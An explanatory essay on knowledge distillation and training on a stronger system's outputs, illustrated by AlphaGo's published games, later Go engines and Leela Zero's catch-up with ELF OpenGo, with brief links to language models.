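# Training on a stronger system's outputs as a way to catch up, in Go and in language models

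## What a system can learn from another system's outputs

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They worked at Google and wanted to compress a large, slow model, or a group of models whose predictions they averaged, into a small one that takes little computation to run for many users. Companies still do this with their own models.

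The technique doesn't require the teacher and the student to have the same owner. A developer who is behind can collect a leader's outputs, such as a Go program's moves or a chatbot's answers, and train on those. This is output imitation, which means training a student to reproduce a teacher's visible outputs without access to the teacher's weights or internal probabilities. People now also call this distillation, and US companies accuse DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of doing it.

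Go and language models both have enough of a public record to try to estimate how much of a leader's advantage a follower can get by training on the leader's outputs, and under what conditions. Go is the simpler case because strength is measured by who wins.

### How a Go engine chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and whoever controls more of it at the end wins. A position has roughly 250 legal moves and a game lasts roughly 150 turns, so no computer can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, dealt with this using two neural networks. Given a position, the policy network assigns each legal move a probability, and the value network estimates who will win.

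In a match, the engine combines both networks in a search, which looks ahead through possible continuations before it settles on a move. Each simulation starts at the current position and walks down a tree of moves, at every step taking the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here P(a) is the policy network's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries from that position, Q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions it led to, and c is a constant. Early on, P(a) largely determines which moves the search tries. As N(a) grows, the second term shrinks and Q(a) matters more, so the search stops favoring a probable-looking move that leads to bad positions. When the search reaches a new position, the value network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages along the path. At the end, the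 engine plays the move it has tried most often.

Search adds a great deal of strength. Go programmers measure strength in Elo, a rating scale from chess. If one player's rating is d points above another's, that player's expected score per game (a win counts 1, a draw ½) is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

An Elo lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. In 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo with a single network that outputs both a policy and a value. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated it at 5,185 with search and at 3,055 when it played the network's most probable move. Taken literally, the gap of 2,130 points means that the network without search would win about one game in 211,000 against the full system. Nobody measured that win rate directly, and the ratings come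 from a statistical fit to games among a pool of players. In *ELF OpenGo*, a paper on Facebook's engine of that name, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) pointed out that Elo ratings also inflate when programmers rate each version of an engine mainly against the previous one. Ratings from separate pools are not directly comparable.

### What a game record keeps

A game record lists the moves and the result. An engine's own training files hold more. Each entry in AlphaGo Zero's files held a position, the probability that the search gave to each of 362 options (361 points and a pass), and the eventual winner. Published records normally leave out the search probabilities. They show which move the engine played, but not whether another came close or how the engine rated its chances.

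Results are also much scarcer than moves. A thousand records of 150 moves hold 150,000 examples of move choice but only a thousand results, and successive positions in a game differ by a single stone. When Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's value network on complete human games, it memorised the outcomes, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. When they used 30 million positions, each from a separate game, the two errors were 0.226 and 0.234. A strong engine needs to both choose moves and judge positions well, but a follower with a modest number of records can expect to copy move choice more easily than judgement of positions.

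### How developers build a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and repeats.

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token across very large amounts of text. The resulting base model continues text rather than answering questions. *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026), a blog analysis, gives the example of a request for a poem about autumn leaves, which a base model may well follow with a list of further poem requests. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the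 high-scoring ones more likely. Some scores come from people's preferences. Others are checkable rewards, which need no teacher, such as a correct sum, a passed software test or, in Go, the result of the game.

A system usually imitates a stronger one during fine-tuning, when it trains on the stronger system's answers instead of answers written by people. By then it has already learned from pretraining, so a good score afterwards does not show how much the stronger system's answers added.

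A chatbot's answer leaves out the same kind of information as a game record, because it shows the token chosen at each step but none of the alternatives. Some models, however, also show a reasoning trace, the intermediate steps they write before the final answer. A follower who obtains the trace gets part of the working, as if a game record included some of the variations the engine considered.

### Outputs, methods and weights

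A follower can obtain a leader's weights and methods as well as its outputs. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, discussed distillation alongside these other routes in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). A model's weights are the numbers that training produced. For a leading language model they probably fill several terabytes, and anyone who holds them has the model's capabilities without needing the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Methods are the designs, training recipes and practical know-how. They often fit into a few sentences, and they spread through published papers or researchers who change employers. Any paying customer can obtain outputs.

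Toner placed distillation mainly under training data. A developer can use it to speed up or skip some phases of training, but not to "steal" a whole model. In her view, there is not enough public evidence to tell how much distillation has boosted Chinese AI development.

It is hard to measure how much a system learns from another system's outputs, because the outputs are often released alongside methods, code or weights that could also help. Facebook's researchers built ELF OpenGo from DeepMind's published methods, starting from random weights. They then released their code, their trained weights and about 20 million of the engine's games. Any of these could explain why another Go program improved after the release. To attribute the improvement to the games, one would need a program that used none of the other material, or a test of the same program just before and just after it trained on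 the games.

### Full probabilities and single samples

Hinton and his co-authors trained the student on the teacher's full set of probabilities, which they called soft targets. For one training example the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

soft loss = −Σ p(a) · ln q(a)

where p(a) is the teacher's probability for option a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over all options. A follower who has only the output knows just the option a* that the teacher produced, and trains on

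hard loss = −ln q(a*)

This is the same formula with p set to 1 for a* and to 0 for everything else. DeepMind's programmers made that substitution when they trained a comparison network on human games. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, did the equivalent for machine translation. They ran the teacher over the training sentences, kept the best translation it found for each, and trained the student on those translations.

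An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a Go position has three sensible moves and the teacher plays A.

| | Move A | Move B | Move C | Soft loss | Hard loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.898 (lowest possible) | |
| Student 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.921 | 0.693 |
| Student 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.198 | 0.693 |

Student 2 has B and C badly wrong, but the hard loss is the same for both students because both give A a probability of 0.5. The soft and hard targets also correct the student differently. A training step pushes the student's raw score for each option in proportion to p − q. For Student 2, the soft target pushes A up by 0.1 and B up by 0.2, and pushes C down by 0.3. The hard target pushes A up by 0.5 and both B and C down, even though Student 2 already rates B below the teacher's 30%.

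More samples help if the teacher draws its moves at random from its own probabilities. If the same position came up a thousand times, B would appear about 300 times and the average hard loss would approach the soft loss. Exact positions seldom recur, though a network does average over similar ones. But an engine that always plays its most-visited move would play A every time, so no number of repeats would reveal how good B was.

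The small probabilities can carry a surprising amount. In a test on handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues noted that one image of a 2 might get a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and another image the reverse, which tells the student something about the shapes. Numbers that small barely affect the loss. So they divided the network's raw scores z by a "temperature" T before turning them into probabilities,

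q(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

and a T above 1 evens out the distribution. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they adjusted one number, the student's general bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. Hard labels from the same images would have given it nothing to go on.

### Why a copy can fail away from its examples

The training examples come from situations that the teacher got into. Once the student acts for itself, its own moves determine what it faces next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Say the student errs with probability ε per step in situations like the teacher's, and the task has T steps. If each error stood alone, one would expect εT of them. But an error can take the student somewhere its training never covered, where nothing limits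 its error rate, and it may then go wrong at every remaining step. There are T occasions for a first error, and each can spoil up to T steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost of the task and each step costs between 0 and 1. They also point to problems in which the extra cost really does grow with the square of the length.

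Take a student with a 1% chance of leaving familiar ground at each move. The chance that it stays on familiar ground for 100 moves is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%, so the chance that it leaves at some point is about 63%. If it never finds its way back, it spends on average 37 of the 100 moves in unfamiliar positions. Over 10 moves the average is 0.53 and over 20 moves it is 1.97, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the damage. (By 100 moves the growth has started to flatten, since a game of 100 moves cannot contain more than 100 bad ones.)

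Language models have the same problem, because each token a model writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a student that makes an early mistake its teacher never makes and then drifts further and further from anything in its training, particularly in long answers.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The student acts, the teacher states what it would have done in each situation the student reached, and those answers join the training set for the next round. The student's extra loss then grows with T instead of T², provided that the teacher could recover from a single mistake with little further loss. Because the teacher must answer new questions, a follower could in principle use DAgger with access to a running engine or chatbot, but not with only a folder of game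 records.

Language-model developers use a relative of the method, on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text that the student wrote. The usual version relies on the teacher's probabilities for each token, so it suits developers who can run the teacher themselves. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5, all Chinese models, among those trained with it. The paper also reports that even a higher-scoring teacher helps the student only if the two models' patterns of reasoning are compatible and the teacher has capabilities beyond what the student's own training covered.

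Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain imitation can avoid this quadratic growth. They assumed a teacher that always makes the same choice in the same situation, and a student that uses one set of parameters throughout and can represent the teacher exactly. If the student trains on the hard loss given above, its shortfall relative to the teacher grows only in proportion to the length of the task. Quadratic growth can return when the teacher's choices are partly random. For a Go engine, exact representation is the doubtful assumption, because a student network would have to reproduce in a single pass what the teacher found in thousands of simulations. The T² bound describes a worst case, and how close a real student comes to it has to be tested.

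### How a student can pass its teacher

Pure imitation trains a system to match the stronger one. To surpass it, the system needs something more, and the two main additions are search and a checkable reward, both discussed above.

AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 Elo without search and 5,185 with it. Even a perfect copy of the network would be weaker than many engines if it played without search, but a follower can train a network on a teacher's moves and then add its own search. More search during play can also make up for a weaker network. Tian and colleagues found that doubling the simulations per move still added about 200 Elo to their finished engine. If that rate held, a student 400 points behind could draw level with four times the search, so a fair test of what the student learned from the teacher's games would give both engines the same amount of search. The nearest equivalent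 for a language model is to generate many answers and keep one that passes a check.

When a reward can be checked, the student starts by imitating and then practises. In 2016 DeepMind trained a policy network on human moves, then trained a copy of it further on the results of games against its own earlier versions. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games, a lead of at least 240 points by the Elo formula. The teacher's level does not limit the student here, because the rules of Go determine who won. Language models can get rewards of this kind in mathematics and programming, but not for a history essay. Imitation still matters as a starting point, because a student that never succeeds has no successes to reinforce. But since the student also gains strength from practice, a before-and-after comparison that covers both stages will overstate how much it learned from the teacher.

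### Measuring how much of the gap closes

The natural measure is the share of the teacher's lead that the student makes up:

gap recovered = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

with all three scores from one stated test. Suppose, to invent a case, that a student scores 40% on a mathematics test before imitation and 60% after it, and that the teacher scores 80%. The gap recovered is 20/40, or 50%. On a test of factual knowledge the same student might go from 50% to 52% against a teacher's 90%, which is 2/40, or 5%. Both figures are right. If the teacher's outputs were mostly worked sums, there is no reason to expect them to agree.

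Researchers use a similar ratio, called "performance gap recovered", when a strong model trains on a weak model's labels. Burns and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the formula. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the ratio as invalid when the weak model already outscores the strong one's ceiling. The student-teacher ratio needs the same caution, because it has no meaning when the teacher's lead is zero, and noise can change it drastically when the lead is tiny.

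In the 2015 distillation experiments, a speech recognition student's accuracy on short slices of sound rose from 58.9% to 60.8%, closing 86% of the gap to a teacher that averaged ten models and scored 61.1%. Its word error rate fell from 10.9% to 10.7%, the same as the teacher's. That closes 100% of the gap, but the gap was only 0.2 points, so rounding alone could change that figure a good deal. On handwritten digits, the student's errors fell from 146 to 74, closing 91% of the gap to the teacher's 67. Hinton and colleagues also mention another group's speech model, which closed only 28% of its gap. All of these students learned from their teachers' full probabilities, which a follower with only the outputs does not have.

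How much of the gap a system appears to close depends as much on the scale as on the test. A Go engine that climbs from 2,000 to 2,600 Elo by imitating a teacher rated 3,000 has recovered 60% of the gap in Elo. But its expected score against the teacher has risen from 0.3% to 9.1%. An equal would score 50%, so on that scale the engine has recovered 18% of the gap. Go programmers usually report ratings and language-model developers usually report percentages of correct answers, so recovering 60% of the gap may not represent the same amount of catching up in both fields.

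## The games AlphaGo's makers published, 2016 to 2017

By the end of 2017, anyone who wanted to imitate AlphaGo could download 216 of its games. The most complete list is *AlphaGo*, a page on the website of CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science. It gives the length of every game that became public before the AlphaGo Zero paper of October 2017, so readers can add up the moves.

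| Games | Number | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| Match with Fan Hui, October 2015 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Match with Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 5 | 1,033 |
| Self-play with commentary, 2016 | 3 | 648 |
| Online games as "Master", winter 2016–17 | 60 | 11,244 |
| Match with Ke Jie, May 2017 | 3 | 653 |
| Pair game and team game, May 2017 | 2 | 474 |
| Self-play, May 2017 | 50 | 13,404 |
| Self-play on video, July 2017 | 5 | 1,301 |
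| Total before the AlphaGo Zero paper | 133 | 29,757 |

Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported the five formal games against Fan Hui, the European champion. Hassabis (2016), also of DeepMind, reported the five against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*. DeepMind published the three self-play games with commentary in September 2016, according to American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016).

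The 60 online games came from AlphaGo Master, a later version that played professionals on two public Go servers and won every time. Anyone on the servers could watch, and within days the European Go Federation offered all 60 records for download in *Mysterious Tygem user Master(P) turns out to be AlphaGo* (2017). In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Hassabis and Silver then announced in *AlphaGo's next move* (2017) that it would no longer compete, and published 50 games it had played against itself at full-length time limits.

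DeepMind trained the first AlphaGo policy network on positions from 160,000 games between strong amateurs on the KGS server. The collection had 29.4 million positions, including a million held back for testing. The published AlphaGo games contain 29,757 positions, or 0.10% as many. People made about half the moves in the games they took part in, so AlphaGo chose only about 22,600 of the moves, which lowers the figure to 0.08%. Rotating and reflecting the board turns each position into eight, but DeepMind did this with the human games too, so the ratio doesn't change.

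DeepMind released another 83 games with the AlphaGo Zero paper. AlphaGo Zero plays the version that beat Lee Sedol in 20 of them and Master in another 20. The remaining 43 are self-play games from successive stages of training. The earliest of these are poor examples to imitate, because Silver and colleagues wrote that after three hours of training the program chased captures much as a human beginner does. If the 83 games average 224 moves, like the earlier ones, they bring the total to about 48,000 positions, or 0.16% of the human collection.

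The records contained only 216 game results from which a network could learn to judge positions. DeepMind's first value network had memorised the results even when trained on 160,000 of them.

DeepMind had far more games to work with. Okun reported from the Ke Jie match that David Silver, who led the research, told an audience there that the version then playing had trained on the games of earlier versions because these were now the best data available. This suggests that AlphaGo's games were good training material in bulk. In the discussion *AlphaGo vs. AlphaGo*, the forum user ez4u complained that DeepMind had released 50 self-play games out of perhaps a hundred million. Another user there wondered whether DeepMind wanted to stop two rival engines, Fine Art and DeepZenGo, from using the rest to improve. Neither user offered any evidence about DeepMind's motives.

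### The teaching tool

In December 2017 DeepMind released something that could have been more useful to an imitator than all of the games. AlphaGo Teach let players step through about 6,000 popular openings and compare human moves with AlphaGo's. DeepMind drew them from 231,000 human games and from 75 that AlphaGo had played against people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Learn Go tips from Google DeepMind’s champion AI, AlphaGo* (2017). (The table above also gives 75, if one counts the pair game and the team game.)

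Fan Hui, who was working with DeepMind by then, said AlphaGo Teach contained more than 20,000 variations and over 370,000 moves, each with an estimate of the chance of winning (quoted in Yicai Global's *DeepMind Unveils AlphaGo Teach to Inspire Players to Explore Ancient Game*). According to a list of AlphaGo resources at the University of Alberta, the estimates came from 10 million simulations. For comparison, AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move in its training games.

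The tool therefore held about 12 times as many moves as the 133 earlier games, along with evaluations, which game records leave out. Developers could have trained a value network directly on those evaluations instead of on one win or loss per game. But the evaluations covered only openings, so a network trained on them would have had no guidance for the middle game. They also came from Master, which AlphaGo Zero had already beaten by 89 games to 11, and the method behind AlphaGo Zero had been public for two months. There is no sign that the developers of the engines discussed below used the tool for training.

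### Openings and test positions

A small set of games is most informative about openings. Every game starts from an empty board, so the same positions recur often in the first few moves and hardly ever later.

AlphaGo's best-known novelty was the early 3-3 invasion, in which a player places a stone on the third line from both edges, inside a corner that the opponent has started to claim. This secures the corner at once, but the textbook continuation gives the opponent so much influence over the rest of the board that experts had long advised against the invasion in the opening. DeepMind explained that AlphaGo leaves out some of the usual exchanges, which makes the corner slightly less secure but gives the opponent less influence outside it. Professionals soon tried the idea. Michael Redmond, a professional, went through the self-play games one by one on video, and his videos had nearly 90,000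 views by October 2017 (Garlock, 2017, *Self-taught AlphaGo Zero bests all previous versions in record time*).

An engine developer could use such openings too, and would need only a handful of game records rather than millions. Because the policy network steers the search, an engine that has never seen a good early invasion may not discover it for a long time. Starting some self-play games from AlphaGo's openings would force the engine to explore them, and the results would show whether the moves worked for it.

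Developers could also use the records to test an engine. With 22,600 AlphaGo moves, they can measure how often the engine picks the same move, to within about 0.7 percentage points if the positions are treated as independent (they aren't quite). A low score in some type of position might point to a weakness. But DeepMind's own experiments are the best evidence that agreement with a strong player's moves can be a badly misleading measure of overall strength.

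### Predicting moves and winning games

For the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues trained two networks of the same design, one to predict the moves in the KGS amateur games and the other only through self-play. They then tested both networks, and a larger self-play network that had trained for 40 days instead of three, on games between professionals.

| Training | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
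|---|---|---|
| Human games, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The network that had learned from people was better at predicting professionals' moves, even against the larger network. It was also the weaker player. The self-play program overtook it within the first 24 hours of training. (The last column is less certain. These figures favor self-play, but the paper's text credits the human-trained network with the better predictions of who would win.)

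In 2016 DeepMind found that small gains in predicting human moves made AlphaGo much stronger. But the team was comparing networks that had all learned from the same human games. The percentage of moves that match a human's is a poor guide to which network will win when one copies people and the other has found its own way of playing.

The KGS players were far weaker than AlphaGo, so the failure of training on their games doesn't prove that training on AlphaGo's games would fail. In a closer test from the same paper, Silver and colleagues trained four networks of different designs on the same 2 million AlphaGo Zero self-play games, including the search probabilities. Each network then played with the same search. A newer type of layer added more than 600 Elo, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more, partly because the merged network runs faster. Design differences therefore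 produced a gap of roughly 1,200 Elo between networks trained on identical data. An outside developer in the summer of 2017 had only roughly 130 AlphaGo games, without search probabilities.

Better methods also made the human games more useful. To prevent memorisation, the team gave the prediction of results only a hundredth of its normal weight in training. The merged network's error on new KGS games was then 0.185, half the 2016 value network's 0.37. The change required no extra games, and anyone who read the paper could make it too.

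DeepMind's tournament at five seconds per move also shows how AlphaGo Zero's network, playing without search, compared with the earlier versions of AlphaGo.

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui, 2015) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol, 2016) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (60 online wins) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |

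The network alone rates slightly below the two-year-old AlphaGo Fan and would be expected to score about 37% against it. It was far weaker than the complete engine even though its training was ideal for an imitator. Over 29 million games, DeepMind had trained it to match the probabilities that its own search gave to each move. The comparison isn't exact, because searches took about 0.4 seconds per move in training and five seconds in the tournament. A developer who trained on AlphaGo's games could at least add a similar search, because DeepMind had published a description of AlphaGo's search in January 2016.

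### The engines that followed

Several strong Go engines appeared between 2016 and 2018. Their developers used AlphaGo's published methods, and some said so. None is on record as having trained on AlphaGo's games.

The best-documented program is CGI, from National Chiao Tung University in Taiwan. In *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017) listed their training data as KGS games by players of 6 dan or above, a collection of professional games called GoGoD, and 30 million games that their own policy network played against itself. They modelled their networks and search on AlphaGo's, with small changes. Their policy network predicted 56% of moves in the KGS test games, against 57% for AlphaGo's. GoGoD might include a few of AlphaGo's public matches, but they would be a tiny fraction of the collection.

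The Taiwanese team generated its 30 million games in about three weeks with four consumer graphics cards. These games were played fast and without search, so AlphaGo's moves were certainly better. But the university group could produce more games in a few seconds than DeepMind had released in two years, and each game added a result for a value network to learn from.

The Chinese company Tencent developed Fine Art, which won the main computer Go tournament in Tokyo in March 2017. Its team leader, Liu Yongsheng, told Synced (2017) that Fine Art had trained on human games and self-play, and that its architecture more or less followed DeepMind's 2016 paper. He credited its progress to new reinforcement-learning methods and a more accurate value network, and said top professionals had helped by finding weaknesses in its play. He didn't mention training on AlphaGo's games.

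The dates support him, at least for the early stages. Tencent's first demo, in March 2016, played at the level of an intermediate amateur. The program had passed amateur 6 dan by the end of June, and it beat a professional on August 23. At that point the public had ten AlphaGo match games, with about a thousand moves by AlphaGo, which is too few to train a professional-level network.

The later stages are harder to explain. Fine Art's win rate against national and world champions settled at around 90% after mid-February 2017, some six weeks after the Master games. About half of the Master games were played on Fox, Tencent's own server, so the company certainly had the records and may have included them in its database of human games, but 60 games would have been a very small addition. Only Liu's explanation is supported by direct testimony.

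The developers of DeepZenGo, a Japanese engine, gave less detail in public. Replying to Morawiecki (2017), *Zen lost to Mi Yu Ting*, co-developer Hideki Kato wrote that the value network had trained under Chinese rules with a komi (the points White receives for moving second) of 7.5. This explained why the engine misjudged a close game played with a komi of 6.5, but Kato didn't identify the training games in that reply. They could have come from DeepZenGo's self-play under those rules or from AlphaGo's self-play.

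Players looked for AlphaGo's influence in DeepZenGo's moves. One poster in Uberdude's *DeepZenGo thread* claimed that the engine sometimes copied AlphaGo. Uberdude, a strong British amateur, looked more closely at the early 3-3 invasion. DeepZenGo didn't play the invasion, but when opponents did, it often gave the same reply as AlphaGo. He didn't know whether the engine had trained on AlphaGo's self-play games, and thought such a small sample would have had little effect.

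Similar moves are weak evidence that an engine copied AlphaGo. By late 2017 many people were playing AlphaGo's openings, so an engine could have learned them from recent human games. It could also have found them on its own. AlphaGo Zero never saw a human game, yet it rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals had worked out over centuries. Nobody has published a comparison of any of these engines trained with and without AlphaGo's games, so we can't calculate how much of the gap with AlphaGo those games helped close.

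There is even less public information about Golaxy, a Chinese engine. Its developers don't appear to have publicly described its training data. Tian and colleagues list it with Fine Art and DeepZenGo among the proprietary programs built on the approach of AlphaGo Zero and its successor, AlphaZero. As outsiders, they could vouch for the general method but not for the training data.

Engineers at WeChat, Tencent's messaging service, built PhoenixGo by implementing the algorithm from the AlphaGo Zero paper and trained it on idle company servers, according to the WeChat Backend Team's *How PhoenixGo Turned AlphaGo Zero into a Champion AI Using Cloud Resources*. Tian and colleagues count PhoenixGo among the projects that tried to match AlphaGo Zero without external data, which excludes AlphaGo's games as well as human ones. PhoenixGo won the 2018 World AI Go Championship.

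## Leela Zero and the games of ELF OpenGo, 2018 to 2019

Leela Zero is a better case for studying imitation than the engines above, because a far stronger engine became available partway through its training and its users recorded the match results. Gian-Carlo Pascutto started it as an open-source attempt to reproduce AlphaGo Zero. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) dates its first release to October 25, 2017 and the end of its training to February 15, 2021. Volunteers ran the self-play games on their own graphics cards. According to Leela Zero's introductory notes, working together would reduce the time they needed to get a good network to less than 1,700 years.

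On May 2, 2018, Facebook released the weights and code of ELF OpenGo. Tian and Zitnick (2018), in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, reported that it had beaten Leela Zero's network of April 25 by 198 games to 2, with 50 seconds per move for each side. They had first announced 200–0, from a test that gave Leela Zero too little time. Volunteers then converted ELF's weights to run inside Leela Zero's search program. According to Uberdude, in *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights*, their first conversion was faulty and they called off its match. On about May 4, a corrected version beat Leela Zero's best network by 402 games to 29.

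Players call this first ELF network v0. Facebook followed it in July with v1, which PyTorch's *Releases* describes as v0 with some further training. In February 2019, Facebook released v2, which it had retrained from scratch. With v2 it published the 20 million self-play games from that training run and 1,500 intermediate networks, according to Facebook's *FAIR open-sources new ELF OpenGo data set, research, and insights*.

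Those 20 million games came too late to explain how Leela Zero caught up, because it had already closed most of the gap. Any ELF games that helped before then were ones the volunteers generated themselves with the released weights.

### How the training loop worked

A volunteer's computer downloaded the current best network, played a game against itself and uploaded the data. The search used 3,200 simulations per move, with some noise added so that the games would include moves the network wouldn't normally try. As in AlphaGo Zero, the data included the search's probabilities.

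A training program then drew positions from a window of recent games. In AlphaGo Zero, which Leela Zero copied, the window held the most recent 500,000 games. An outside engine's games can therefore train the network directly only while they remain in the window. After that, they affect it only through what it has already learned and the games it goes on to play.

A newly trained network had to beat the current best network in a match to replace it. AlphaGo Zero required a win rate of at least 55% over 400 games. Leela Zero's FAQ describes a version of this match that could stop early. A statistical test checked the score during the match, and the new network replaced the best one once the test showed with 95% confidence that it met the 55% standard. A network with little chance of reaching 55% could fail after a few dozen games.

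To turn a win rate p into an Elo difference, one reverses the formula for the expected score:

d = 400 · log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

A 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points. ELF won 402 of 431 games, or 93.3%, which corresponds to a lead of 457 points. Given sampling error over that many games, the plausible range is roughly 400 to 540 points.

Facebook's longest series against Leela Zero, 980 wins to 18, implies a gap of nearly 700 Elo points. But Facebook gave each side 50 seconds per move, enough for about 80,000 simulations by ELF, while the volunteers' server normally allowed 3,200. The 457-point gap is the better starting figure here because later matches on the server used conditions similar to those behind it.

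### Whether ELF's games entered the training

Leela Zero collected games played by ELF's network. The documentation for the volunteers' server, *leela-zero-server*, describes a database that files each self-play game under the code of the network that played it, and gives a code for ELF. In the summer of 2018, the forum user jlt noted that the project's website listed ELF self-play games. Neither source shows that the training program used these games.

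The clearest statement that Leela Zero trained on ELF data comes from outside the project. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, David Wu (2019) wrote that Leela Zero had used data from stronger ELF networks "at various points", and that this probably made it learn faster than it would have unaided. The source of the data mattered to Wu because he was comparing how much computation it had taken to train ELF, Leela Zero and his own engine, KataGo, which later passed both. A user in the *Leela Zero progress thread* also wrote, in mid-2018, that the project was using ELF data to speed up training.

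Other people who followed the project were less sure. 361points, a website that studied Leela Zero's openings, didn't know whether ELF's games had gone into the training. Uberdude wrote that one experimental network had trained on Leela Zero's games and "maybe some Elf games".

So some ELF games very likely entered Leela Zero's training, but neither the server documentation nor Wu gives a starting date or a proportion. How much these games added to Leela Zero's strength is unproved. Their effect was probably small if they made up 1% of the training window, but it could have been large if they made up half.

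The volunteers had more than game records. They could run ELF's network for as many games as they liked and store its search probabilities. Even if training on this data were proven to help, the benefit would only be an upper limit on what a follower could gain from game records alone.

### From 93% to an even match

ELF v0 never changed, so it is a good yardstick. Uberdude collected its results in chut's forum thread *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?* The Elo leads below are calculated from the win rates.

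| Date (2018) | Leela Zero network | Blocks | ELF v0's win rate | ELF v0's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 4 | about #131 | 15 | 93.3% | 457 |
| May 9–10 | #136 | 15 | 94% | 478 |
| May 20 | #141 | 15 | 90% | 382 |
| July 29 | #157 | 15 | 72.5% | 168 |
| July 30 | #159 | 20 | 79.5% | 235 |
| August 16 | #166 | 20 | 74.0% | 182 |
| August 25 | #172 | 20 | 69.7% | 145 |

(Uberdude dated the second match May 5, but other users' records put the promotion of that network on May 9.)

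A block is a group of layers, and adding blocks lets a network learn more but makes it slower. By the end of July, Leela Zero had closed 289 points (63%) of the 457-point gap without adding blocks, so a larger network can't explain this part of the catch-up.

A match from about June is consistent with the same trend. In *LZ's progression*, a thread on the same forum, the user Vargo reported that #147 needed eight times as many simulations as ELF v0 to play about evenly with it, winning 51 games to 49. A similar network, #145, had gained about 100 Elo when he doubled its simulations from 3,200 to 6,400. Eight times as many simulations is three doublings, so ELF's lead in June was probably around 300 Elo.

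Moving to 20 blocks brought no gain at first. In 30 games at equal time, network #157 beat the larger #159 by 19 to 11. A month later, #172 was only slightly better against ELF than #157 had been.

Networks with 40 blocks did much better. A volunteer, bjiyxo, trained several as an experiment in the summer of 2018. Uberdude (2018), in *Learning Elfish*, reported that one scored 42% against ELF v1 and a later one 47%, compared with 19% for the 20-block #166. In Elo, ELF v1 led #166 by about 250 points and the better 40-block network by 21. The design accounts for only part of this improvement. The matches probably gave both networks the same number of simulations, and a 40-block network takes about twice as long to run each one. According to the *Leela Zero progress thread*, the better 40-block network's training data also combined ELF's games with Leela Zero's.

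By February 2019 the main Leela Zero networks had 40 blocks, and network #204 led the new ELF v2 by 60 games to 34 at equal simulations. In *Elf OpenGo paper released*, Uberdude warned that Leela Zero was probably using more than twice as much time as ELF. The following month, users compared the engines at roughly equal time, some by allowing 60 seconds per move and others by giving Leela Zero 1,600 simulations and ELF 3,200. The scores come from *LZ's progression*.

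| Leela Zero network | Condition | Leela Zero wins | ELF v2 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| #211 | 60 seconds | 5 | 22 |
| #213 | 60 seconds | 12 | 14 |
| #213 | half the simulations | 18 | 19 |
| #214 | half the simulations | 22 | 28 |
| #214 | half the simulations | 26 | 51 |
| #214 | 60 seconds | 11 | 15 |

ELF v2's 19–18 win came from only 37 games, too few to show that the two sides were equally strong. An ELF 100 Elo weaker or 125 Elo stronger could easily have produced the same score. Across the five matches against #213 and #214, ELF won 127–89, a lead of about 60 Elo. Tian and colleagues rated v2 about 150 points above v0, so Leela Zero had probably passed v0, the network it had been trying to catch since May 2018, while remaining a little behind v2, Facebook's newest.

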